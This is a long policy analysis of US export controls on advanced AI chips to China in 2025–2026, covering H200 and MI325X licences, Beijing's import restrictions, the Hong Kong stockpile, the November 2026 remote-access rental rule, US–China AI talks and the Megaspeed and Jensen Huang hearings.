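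This objection is weaker if China would race anyway. Beijing had made AI a national priority by 2017, five years before the first broad chip controls, and Chinese companies have commercial reasons to build better models whatever Washington does. Controls probably strengthened China's commitment to its own chip industry, as the pressure on companies to avoid the H20 suggests. There is much less evidence that the controls made Chinese laboratories more careless.

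A second worry is Taiwan, where TSMC makes nearly all of the best AI chips. A war that stopped production would hurt both the United States and China while China can buy those chips, but China has less to lose if only America and its partners can buy them. If Chinese leaders came to believe that the United States was months away from a permanent advantage, they might see blockading or destroying the factories as the last way to prevent it. Amodei sees short timelines as a reason controls are more valuable, but they also increase this danger.

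Selling China older chips would do little to reduce the risk of a war over Taiwan. Bloomberg Intelligence estimates H200 sales at about $10 billion a year, which is tiny compared with what such a war would cost China. The concern applies more to a very large American lead, however Washington achieves it, than to licensing one chip.

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang took up that problem in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argued that any great power would sabotage a rival's attempt to build a system that could dominate it, starting with spying and covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, perhaps bombing data centres. Knowing that the other could do this would discourage each side from racing for superintelligence. They called the result "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War doctrine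 of mutual assured destruction.

On this view, a large lead would provoke an attack rather than give the leader undisturbed time for safety work. But Hendrycks and his co-authors still wanted governments to track advanced chips as they track enriched uranium, chiefly to keep them from terrorists and rogue states, and did not conclude that the United States should sell chips freely. They also wanted more chip factories in America in case of a war over Taiwan. This kind of deterrence works only if a government notices that a rival's project has become dangerous and disables it in time. If AI research speeds up as much as the AI Futures Project expects, the government might have only months or weeks to do so, and an attack on a data centre could start the war that deterrence was meant to prevent.

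Amodei also recognised a moral objection to the controls. He wrote that he did not want to deny China the benefits of AI in science and medicine, only military dominance. But the same H200 can be used to search for a cancer drug or train a military model, and withholding it prevents both. In February 2025 ChinaTalk interviewed him about the tension between controls and his belief that AI would broadly improve human life. Letting Chinese hospitals and universities use American models or rented chips under supervision could reduce that tension, though Anthropic's own rules have excluded such customers since September 2025.

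### Tracking chips to enforce an agreement

Some advocates want controls mainly as groundwork for a treaty. An agreement to limit the largest training runs would need inspectors, and chips are easier to inspect than algorithms. Only a few companies can make them, they draw a lot of power, and a large training run needs thousands of them in one place or linked by fast connections.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence, published a draft agreement in November 2025. The United States and China would lead it, and members would bring any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into monitored sites. The draft would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, less than a tenth of what the largest models of 2023 took. At 40 percent of peak speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to complete such a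 run:

10<sup>24</sup> ÷ (16 × 989 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 0.4 × 86,400) ≈ 1,830 days

A cheater with a cluster just under the threshold would therefore make slow progress, although better training methods would get more out of each operation. To catch bigger violations, inspectors would have to know where the chips are and what they are computing. The location checks in the Chip Security Act would help only with locating the chips.

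An advocate with this aim might prefer monitored sales to a ban that speeds up Chinese production, because a chip that Nvidia sells with tracking could be easier to include in a treaty than one that Huawei makes at home. But Beijing would have to accept the tracking, and in July 2025 it treated even the possibility of tracking as a security threat. Controls on chipmaking equipment fit the aim better because they limit the number of factories that inspectors would have to watch.

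### The US–China AI dialogue

The two governments took a much smaller step on September 20, 2026, when Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country warn the other of serious AI incidents. Greer said the talks did not cover controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, which Beijing had wanted to reopen more consistently than anything else (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

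After Xi's state visit to Washington that week, the White House announced a communication channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, which would meet again by November. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained what kind of incident would justify using the channel. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced the same two measures. Neither it nor the White House passage on the dialogue mentioned chips.

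Neither government publicly made the AI dialogue conditional on chip policy, but the same officials handled AI, tariffs and rare earths. China's commerce ministry described the first AI talks as part of the trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Washington had bargained over the H20 through the trade channel in 2025, so Beijing had some reason to expect it could raise the H200 or Blackwell there too.

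Bessent said in a speech on November 10 that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) and other outlets carrying the Reuters report. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. China was no more eager to slow down. Its foreign ministry had warned against "fear-mongering" when American companies called for a slower pace, Curi and Caputo report, and Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) quotes a spokesman who wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI.

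The November summit was a small test of whether export controls spoil cooperation. On November 16 the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. Three days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Biden and Xi had reached a narrower understanding in 2024, about the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new controls evidently did not prevent this modest agreement. But it required little of either leader, since neither had proposed letting AI start military operations on its own, and it included no inspections.

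A slowdown or a limit on training would require much more of China, which would want something in return. The obvious thing to offer is American chips, which Greer had kept out of the AI talks. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts think the new curbs would test the improved relationship. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that their trade truce would run until January 10, 2027.

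## What was licensed, delivered and refused in 2026

Chip sales to China were slow while Congress argued over how to restrict them. Between December 2025 and May 2026, BIS approved exports of almost 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies. By late October Nvidia had sold roughly a tenth of that number, mainly because the Chinese government let so few into the country. Nvidia stopped shipping the chips in November.

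### From the first applications to the first deliveries

Nvidia applied for licences soon after Trump's announcement of December 8, 2025. Eleven days later it asked to export 445,000 H200s to Tencent alone, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026), an automated account of BIS's licensing records. But on February 24, 2026, David Peters, the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

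News of the licences came out in May. BIS had approved about ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and the online retailer JD.com, and had cleared Lenovo and Foxconn as distributors. Each buyer could purchase up to 75,000 chips, but none had received any, according to press reports summarised by TrendForce, a market research firm.

More buyers emerged in July. One was the telecommunications company ZTE, according to The Standard's *ZTE among Chinese firms licensed to purchase Nvidia's H200 chips, documents show*. Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, still described deliveries as negligible in mid-July, and Kessler told the House committee that there had been "very few".

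The first sizeable deliveries came in the summer, when ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reported them on August 19, citing the Financial Times. By early November, several large Chinese internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

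Nvidia's accounts suggest a similar total. On November 17 Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, said the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre chips of the H200's generation in the quarter ending October 25. That is 60,000 chips at $40,000 each, or 80,000 at $30,000. The US government would have received at most about $600 million from the 25 percent duty on those sales. ServerNews' *Власти США разрешили продать ИИ-ускорители Tencent, Baidu и Alibaba* (2026), a Russian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, puts the sales at 2.2 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, up from 1 percent in the previous quarter. AMD has not said whether it delivered any of its licensed chips.

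### Who got licences

On November 19 Mast used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to publish BIS's normally confidential records on the two chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) calls this the most detailed disclosure in the act's history. BIS's summary, dated May 11, lists 21 approved applications for 879,868 chips. Companies had asked to sell 3,444,160. BIS marked the licences "Approved, not shipped", so the totals don't count deliveries.

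EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists the largest buyers. The table groups subsidiaries with their parent companies.

| Buyer | Nvidia chips | AMD chips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 | 150,000 |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 | 150,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | – | 75,000 |
| DiDi (ride-hailing) | – | 75,000 | 75,000 |
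| Kuaishou (video) | – | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | – | 43,000 |
| BYD (electric cars) | 4,000 | – | 4,000 |
| Other approvals | | | 307,868 |
| All approvals | | | 879,868 |

AMD accounts for 300,000 of the 572,000 chips in the named rows, although the public argument was almost entirely about Nvidia. AMD's MI325X is also faster at arithmetic than the H200, so those 300,000 chips are equivalent to almost 400,000 H200s by TPP. The AMD licences mean that BIS had approved at most about 580,000 H200s by May, well under the roughly 900,000 that CNAS thought the January cap would allow.

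The limit of 75,000 chips seems to have applied to each licence. ByteDance and Tencent both got twice that number because their subsidiaries obtained separate approval for AMD chips.

Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, thought the records showed restraint. Rasgon told CNBC that BIS had approved "about one out of every four" chips, as quoted in Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). That share is correct, but BIS could approve a small share of the chips and still approve most of the buyers. According to ServerNews, BIS approved the requests of Tencent, Baidu and BYD in full, and approved 75,000 of the 950,000 chips Alibaba wanted. The cut to Alibaba's request accounts for a third of the difference between what companies requested and what BIS approved.

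The account of Tencent conflicts with the December application for 445,000 H200s, about three times what Tencent got. Nvidia may have replaced that application with a smaller one after BIS set its limits. If other sellers did the same, the 3.4 million total includes some orders twice, and BIS approved more than a quarter of the real demand.

According to the committee, Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as "low" in every application. The committee suspects that some of the intermediaries in Nvidia's applications were fronts for smugglers. Gregory Meeks, its senior Democrat, said BIS "seemed to approve licenses for advanced chips to China with little scrutiny". BIS replied that several agencies are consulted on each decision. The Commerce Department said it was following the January rule, which imposes "significant additional national security-related requirements" on applicants.

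### Buyers on the Pentagon's list

Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD are on the Defense Department's list of "Chinese military companies". Together they account for 272,000 of the approved chips, or 31 percent. McGuire called it "astonishing" that over 30 percent of the chips "sent to China" had gone to such companies, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). His percentage is correct for approvals, but the records do not show where any chips went.

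Tencent was the only one of the four companies on the list when BIS issued the licences, and it accounted for 17 percent of the approved chips. ServerNews reports that Tencent has been on the list since January 2025. The Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD in February 2026, withdrew that version of the list, and named them again in June.

The dates are a weak defence of the other three approvals, because BIS consults the Pentagon on licence applications and the Pentagon had named all three companies months before it put them on the list for good. But the list mainly keeps companies out of Pentagon contracts and does not by itself bar them from buying American chips. The January rule forbids military use of the chips, which is narrower than forbidding sales to buyers with military links.

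### Beijing's limits on buying

China had begun restricting the H200 before BIS issued most of the licences. Reuters reported in mid-January that Chinese customs officials had told agents the chip could not enter the country. Later that month, during a visit by Huang, regulators agreed in principle to let ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent buy some H200s. The Standard's *China gives nod to ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy Nvidia's H200* reports that officials had told companies to buy the chips only when necessary, and had discussed making them buy Chinese chips in a set proportion to their H200s.

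The approval in January did not lead to deliveries. In May, Chinese companies paused their purchases after pressure to favour domestic chips, including Huawei's, according to *Nvidia's China AI chip sales remain frozen despite U.S. approval*, an article from the investor news service Barchart. Every order needed separate permission from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency.

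By July officials had clarified their policy, telling Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training but should use Chinese processors first for inference. The Information reported that total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips.

This division suits Beijing well. Chinese chips are weakest at training, because Huawei's software tends to fail in large clusters. Inference needs many chips but is easier to spread across small clusters, so it gives Huawei a large market where its faults matter less. Under this policy, China gets help with training, and its chipmakers keep the customers that American officials had hoped to take from them.

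By the Institute for Progress's method of comparing total processing performance (TPP), 200,000 H200s would add about a third to what the institute expected Chinese factories to produce in 2026. The 60,000 to 80,000 chips that Nvidia probably sold in the autumn quarter would add 10 to 13 percent. For a single company, 10,000 H200s are enough for experiments and smaller models, but a training run on the scale of 2025's largest would take about 17 months on them.

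### The chips in Hong Kong

Beijing also wanted buyers to keep most of their H200s off the mainland and directed them to Hong Kong. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, but chips there have not passed mainland customs. In August Nvidia held about 500,000 H200s made largely for Chinese customers. By November about 600,000 were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, according to Reuters's sources.

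Tom's Hardware reported that Hong Kong does not have enough power to run the chips. An H200 can draw 700 watts, so the chips would need 420 megawatts, before counting the rest of each server or the cooling.

The stockpile is slightly larger than the most H200s BIS could have approved by May 11, so either BIS approved more in the following months or one of the figures is slightly wrong. At $40,000 each, the stockpile's 600,000 H200s would bring in $24 billion, ten times what Nvidia reported for the quarter, so most of the chips had probably not been paid for.

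Idle chips are a loss for both countries. The stockpile has about as much total processing performance (TPP) as the Institute for Progress expected all of China's factories to produce in 2026. It also ties up memory, which was scarce all year, that could have gone into chips for American buyers. The high-bandwidth memory in 600,000 H200s would be enough for about 470,000 B200s, though Nvidia could recover some of that loss by selling the H200s elsewhere.

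### Why Nvidia stopped

Kress announced the end of the shipments on the call where she gave the sales figure. Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter included none of these chips. Kress did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent, according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The US government had not withdrawn its permission, and Nvidia said it had stopped "despite receiving some licenses".

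Beijing's restrictions explain why sales were small, but not why they ended in November. Sales had just roughly doubled as a share of data-centre revenue, and Nvidia could have kept supplying the few chips that China let in. BIS issued a new rule on November 16, the day before the call, but that rule covered Chinese companies' use of chips in other countries and did not cancel the H200 licences.

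Politics in Washington is the most likely reason Nvidia stopped the sales. Huang, who had lobbied for them for months, had resigned the week before over the allegations about his private life. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that on the day of the call Nvidia also announced a board committee to oversee national security policy and export controls. Harvey Jones, its new chair, said "national security dynamics" were "making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Congress was also about to decide on three bills that Nvidia's opponents supported. Compared with these political risks, giving up 2 percent of data-centre revenue was a small concession, especially since Beijing might have blocked further growth anyway.

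That explanation is based on timing, and Nvidia has not confirmed it. If it is right, the halt is weak evidence of whether the H200 policy was working, because the company would have stopped for reasons unrelated to Chinese demand or the chips' effect on Huawei.

### How many chips China makes

Huawei does not publish how many AI chips it makes, so outsiders have to estimate the number from its supplies. The lowest forecast for 2026 was 275,000 of its 910C chips, a limit that the Institute for Progress inferred from Chinese memory production. The highest was the "few million" that American officials expected. The institute's figure is too low if Chinese memory factories improved quickly, and the officials did not publish their method.

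These forecasts also leave out chips from other Chinese designers, such as Cambricon, and the chips that Alibaba and Baidu design for themselves. Including them would raise China's total, but by less than the companies' sales plans suggest, because these companies compete with Huawei for much of the same factory capacity and memory.

Chinese prices and orders are a useful check on the forecasts. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (roughly $900,000) in mainland China, about three times its price a year earlier. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with the export rules. At list prices the order was worth over $35 billion, more than twice the value of the H20 orders that had alarmed the Institute for Progress in 2025.

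Companies with plenty of good domestic chips would be unlikely to pay triple for a two-year-old design or order millions of weaker foreign cards. This evidence therefore counts against the highest forecasts of Huawei's output, but it does not establish how low that output is, because memory shortages raised chip prices everywhere in 2026, unofficial sellers charge extra for their risk, and some buyers want Nvidia's software more than its speed. Orders may also go undelivered, as had already happened with the H200.

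James (2026), by contrast, argued in August in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the H200 had arrived too late because domestic chips had cornered the Chinese market. Huang had told investors that Nvidia's share there had fallen from 95 percent to zero. But if the government keeps competitors out, domestic suppliers can have almost the whole market and still leave much of the demand unmet, so market share doesn't show whether China has enough chips.

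### How far Chinese models trail

Chinese developers were closer to their American competitors in models than in chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single scale, then measures how long Chinese models take to match scores that American models have already reached. In December 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese, but they still trailed the strongest American models by some months.

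Such estimates compare only models that the public can use. The leading American laboratories had stronger unreleased systems, so the true gap may be wider. Developers can also tune a model for well-known tests, which makes it look closer to the leaders than it is in ordinary work.

A gap of about seven months is a little shorter than the 8 to 17 months expected from a fivefold American advantage in AI supercomputers. Distillation and published research probably explain part of the difference. Smuggled and rented chips also give Chinese developers more compute than domestic production figures suggest.

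Any effect of the H200 sales on the gap would show mostly in 2027, so none of this measures it. The first sizeable deliveries arrived in the summer of 2026, and a laboratory needs months to install a cluster, train a model on it and prepare the model for release.

### The dependence argument after a year

American officials were right to argue that Chinese companies would keep buying Nvidia's chips if they could. The high prices and the order for 3 million graphics cards are strong evidence of this. Inquisitr reports that customers in China and Hong Kong provided about 9.5 percent of Nvidia's revenue in the autumn quarter. By ServerNews's figures, that is more than $10 billion, over four times the income from the H200.

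US officials wrongly assumed that Beijing would let Chinese companies choose which chips to buy. Critics had warned in 2025 that Beijing would protect Huawei's market, and it did, even though this considerably hurt China's own developers. It admitted only a few H200s, for training, and reserved as much inference as it could for domestic chips. Sales on those terms seem unlikely to have left Huawei short of customers.

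BIS's licences also fitted the argument poorly. The software half of the argument depends on keeping Chinese programmers on CUDA, which runs only on Nvidia's chips. AMD's chips use a different platform, ROCm, so a company that moves to the MI325X has to adapt its programs much as it would for Huawei's chips. AMD could still win orders that would otherwise go to Huawei, but its sales would reduce the reliance on CUDA that Lutnick wanted to preserve.

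Supporters of the sales can reply that Beijing must have feared dependence, because it kept 600,000 chips waiting in Hong Kong while its companies paid triple for the same product. This is a fair reading of Beijing's motives, but that fear explains why the plan failed.

The opponents' prediction that the H200 would greatly increase China's compute has not been tested either. That increase did not happen in 2026, but the reason was Beijing rather than American safeguards. BIS had approved enough chips to more than triple the compute that IAPS and McGuire thought China could otherwise expect that year. If the planning agency had wanted more compute quickly, it could have had most of those chips by the summer.

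The record cannot show how China would have behaved under another policy. Beijing might have pushed domestic chips just as hard if the United States had never offered the H200, since it was already discouraging purchases of the H20. It might have pushed them less if Washington had not banned the H20 in April 2025 and then talked openly about addiction. Some Chinese companies may have put off ordering from Huawei while they waited for H200s, which would have helped the American plan without appearing in any sales figure. The dependence argument is also as much about the 2030s as about 2026, because programmers take years to leave a platform, so a year in which few chips arrived is a poor test of it.

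### Export controls on American models

The Commerce Department was much stricter with Anthropic, an American developer, that summer. On June 12, 2026, it used export controls to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The licences for H200s and MI325Xs, including Tencent's, remained in place throughout. In the same month the Pentagon put Alibaba, Baidu and BYD back on its list.

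The administration had recently asked developers to join a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Trump's executive order on the framework explicitly stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. Lawfare argues that the government had still created a licensing system in practice.

The administration's official reasons are easier to compare for chips than for models, because the Commerce Department defended the chip licences by citing the conditions in a published rule. There was no equivalent rule for models, and The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework.

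The two decisions may be consistent. Someone can misuse a finished model the day they gain access to it, while a shipment of H200s takes months to become a trained model or a working service, so an official worried mainly about immediate misuse could reasonably act against the model first. An official worried about China's long-term capability would have had more reason to hesitate over the chips, because they can train and run many generations of models and Washington cannot recall them once they arrive.

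## The rental rule and the Nvidia hearings, September to December 2026

On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence" in letters, press statements, websites and policy documents. He argued in the order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), that frontier technology could now do more than the older term was coined to describe, and that the new name better conveyed its potential in fields such as science and medicine, according to *特朗普签署行政令 美官方将“人工智能”改称为“超级智能”* (Zhang, 2026), a report for Chinese state television.

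Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that the order applies the new name, SI, to whatever US law already defines as AI. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set, so a program that suggests films now counts as super intelligence. Researchers usually reserve the term for a system far more capable than the best human experts in almost every field. Trump gave Kratsios, his science adviser, 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress.

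Trump had proposed the name at the United Nations a week earlier, complaining that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then held a vote on social media, where "super intelligence" beat "superior intelligence" with 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes. Six technology executives also signed the document he posted, including Huang and Amodei, who had disagreed about chip sales for nearly two years. Because both men could sign it, the text gives little guidance on what the government should export, and the order is weak evidence of how powerful officials think AI is.

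The new name appeared in chip policy within seven weeks, when BIS announced a rule in mid-November on remote access to what it called "advanced super intelligence (SI) chips and servers".

### How the rental rule works

Until then, a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could usually rent them abroad, because BIS had held since 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that renting was not an export. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, had gained access to about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Shipping those chips to Shanghai would have required a licence that BIS was refusing to grant, but renting them appeared to be legal.

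The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 restricts such rentals by regulating the chips. A company needs a licence to export an advanced chip, send it from one foreign country to another or transfer it within a foreign country if the company knows that the chip will go into a data centre that gives Chinese companies more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power. A company counts as Chinese if its headquarters or its ultimate parent's headquarters are in China, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore also counts. The same applies to companies from Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo. The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that BIS has narrowed but not entirely abandoned its old position on renting.

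Morrison Foerster describes several features that make the rule hard to sidestep:

- BIS adds up the chips at "linked data centres", meaning sites that share work over a network and operate as one.
- A later change of use counts. If a Malaysian operator buys chips to serve local banks and then offers them to Chinese customers above the threshold, it needs a licence at that point, even if it was not the original buyer.
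- US export rules often exempt foreign-made products that contain only a little American technology. This rule has no such exemption, so building a controlled chip into a foreign server does not free it from the licence requirement.

Data centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that carry on without one will "face future export restrictions". Because renting is still not an export in itself, the restrictions would mainly threaten an operator's supply of new chips. That should worry most operators, since a data centre that can't buy the next generation soon loses customers.

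The rule gives some shipments already in transit a 30-day grace period. It also exempts "commercial recommender" uses. Recommender systems choose which videos, posts or products an app shows each user. They are central to ByteDance's and Alibaba's businesses, so a broad reading of the exception would exempt a good deal of Chinese demand.

The rule seems not to cover data centres inside the United States, because a chip that an American operator buys and uses at home is never exported. BIS said it was targeting computing arrangements "involving data centers in third countries".

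### Five more countries

Separately, the rule requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, or to move them within one of those countries, whoever the eventual customers are. BIS cited the risk of diversion. American operators are excluded from this requirement if the exporter reports the transaction, but the rental control still applies to, for example, an American cloud company that wants to rent 1,000 H200s in Malaysia to Alibaba.

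The rental rule partly restores the controls that the administration gave up in May 2025, when it stopped enforcing the diffusion rule, but it sets no national quotas. Malaysia and Brazil could now complain of second-tier status, as Commerce had done on behalf of other countries. They could object especially because their data-centre companies need licences that American competitors do not.

The rule also covers chips that Nvidia doesn't design. Since early 2025, chip manufacturers such as TSMC have had to presume that an advanced processor is a restricted data-centre chip unless there is evidence that it isn't. BIS has now given designers it hasn't approved fewer ways to overcome that presumption, depending on where they or their parent companies are based. Huawei had obtained almost 3 million processor dies from TSMC through an intermediary, so better checks at the factory could affect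 China's supply as much as the rental control does.

### What 12 million TPP amounts to

An H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so the threshold is equal to

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H200s.

The threshold is equal to about 758 H200s, which would cost about $30 million at $40,000 each. It is also equal to about 333 B200s, or fewer than five of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. BIS allowed Chinese companies to buy H200s. If all 75,000 of the chips approved for Alibaba were H200s, their combined TPP would be about 1.19 billion, or 99 times the threshold.

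| Amount of computing power | TPP, millions | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold in the rental rule | 12 | 1 |
| Yearly small-order allowance per buyer under the diffusion rule | 26.9 | 2.2 |
| INF Tech's reported 2,300 Blackwells in Indonesia | 83 | 7 |
| 10,000 H200s, as delivered to ByteDance and to Tencent | 158 | 13 |
| 75,000 H200s, as approved for Alibaba | 1,187 | 99 |

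The small-order allowance, which Faegre Drinker (2025) explained to exporters, applied to everything a buyer imported in a year, but the new threshold applies only to what a data centre provides to Chinese companies. An operator could therefore have 50,000 chips at a site and still be below the threshold.

Alibaba's 75,000 chips have 99 times the computing power of the rental threshold, but the threshold does not cap the total that Alibaba may rent. It applies to one site or a group of linked sites, while the chips could be spread over many. Crossing the threshold triggers a licence requirement, and BIS could approve the application. Alibaba's chips also required a licence. The rules on buying are stricter in one respect, because a seller needs a licence to ship even one H200 to China, while a Chinese company can rent 757 of them in Malaysia without its own use triggering the rental control.

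In November BIS officials treated 758 H200s abroad as "significant" computing power for Chinese companies, enough to require a licence. By May they had approved licences for a single Chinese company to use about a hundred times as many in China.

The threshold is much more restrictive for training than for inference. A training run on the scale of 2023's largest models needs about 290,000 H200-days, so 757 chips would take just over a year to complete one. A run on the scale of 2025's largest would take them almost 19 years. For inference, suppose the same chips run a model with 70 billion weights at 40 percent of their peak 8-bit speed. Each token takes 140 billion operations, so together the chips can produce

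757 × 1,979 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 0.4 ÷ (140 × 10<sup>9</sup>) ≈ 4.3 million tokens a second.

That is enough to serve about 85,000 people at once at 50 tokens a second each. The real number would be lower because the chips also have to process prompts. A Chinese company can therefore still run a useful service abroad without US government permission, but it cannot rent enough chips at one site to train a leading model.

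### A BIS rule written by other departments

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

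Commerce's wording, which attributed the rule to other departments, suggests that the department either disagreed with the rule or did not want to be blamed for its effects. The wording also fits an open quarrel between Treasury Secretary Bessent and Commerce Secretary Lutnick. Bessent had already blamed Lutnick for failing to blacklist Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company suspected of diverting chips to China. But Bessent had defended the H20 sales in 2025, so the Treasury's part in the rule does not mean that the China hawks had taken over chip policy.

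The first assessments of the rule came mostly from law firms. Morrison Foerster wrote that the industry had expected only some of the changes, and that the others would have major implications for many kinds of company. It advised operators with several sites to check whether BIS might count those sites together, and to consider separating the chips that serve Chinese customers from the rest. It also warned that BIS had made "contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier data-centre deals involving Chinese users. Companies that relied on the 2009 opinion will want to know whether they could be penalised for those deals.

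When BIS announced the rule, it gave no figure for the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, so it is hard to say with much confidence how much they will lose. The cost to data-centre operators is just as uncertain, but it will be highest for those in Malaysia and its neighbours that built capacity for Chinese tenants. They may have to seek licences, find new customers or leave chips idle. Companies have until January 19, 2027 to send BIS comments, and Morrison Foerster expects the main subjects to include the threshold and how linked sites are added up.

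### The Megaspeed allegations

Megaspeed rents out Nvidia chips from data centres in Southeast Asia. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that the company had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's products since 2023, and that American officials were investigating whether it had helped Chinese companies get around the export rules. At $40,000 per chip, $2 billion would pay for 50,000 chips, or fewer if it also covered servers and networking.

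Some of these chips allegedly ended up in China. Moving them there without a licence would have been a serious export violation. If they stayed in Malaysia or Indonesia and Chinese companies rented them for ordinary commercial work, the arrangement was probably lawful before November 2026.

In May 2025, Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, according to a government timeline that Gioino (2026) describes in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*. Nvidia blocked further sales to the company the following month. It stresses that it acted voluntarily, since Megaspeed was not on the Entity List and BIS had not sent Nvidia an "is informed" letter, the formal notice that a company needs a licence to supply a particular customer.

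Huang has acknowledged an affair with a former Megaspeed executive, which became a national scandal in November 2026. US officials suspect her of spying for China, but Huang denies giving her confidential information or believing that she was a spy. He resigned, and less than two weeks later, on November 23, Nvidia's board voted unanimously to bring him back. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’*, the board said that input from the US government had left it confident that he was not a security risk.

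### What Huang conceded and denied

Huang answered questions under oath for 11 hours on December 1, in a closed interview with the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the House committee on China. Two days later he appeared publicly before the Senate Banking Committee for almost four hours.

In 2025 Huang had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". He no longer says so, but accounts differ on how much his position has changed. In *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), the House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican majority wrote that he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny that it had happened. Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said that Huang had admitted under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China. CBS News reports that Huang testified at the Senate hearing that chips sometimes end up in Chinese hands inside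 computers, but that he had "great confidence" that Nvidia's own customers do not send them there.

Huang's account of Megaspeed also became more cautious over those two days. In his statement for the House interview, he said that Megaspeed "did not divert chips to China, to the best of my knowledge". By December 3, his written testimony read "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China", and he acknowledged that recent press reports had raised more questions. The later version describes his past belief and allows that he may have been wrong.

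He maintained throughout that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them to China. Even if that is true, Nvidia could still have broken the law, because BIS can infer knowledge when a seller deliberately ignores warning signs. The important evidence is therefore what Nvidia's staff found when they checked Megaspeed and why Nvidia stopped selling to it.

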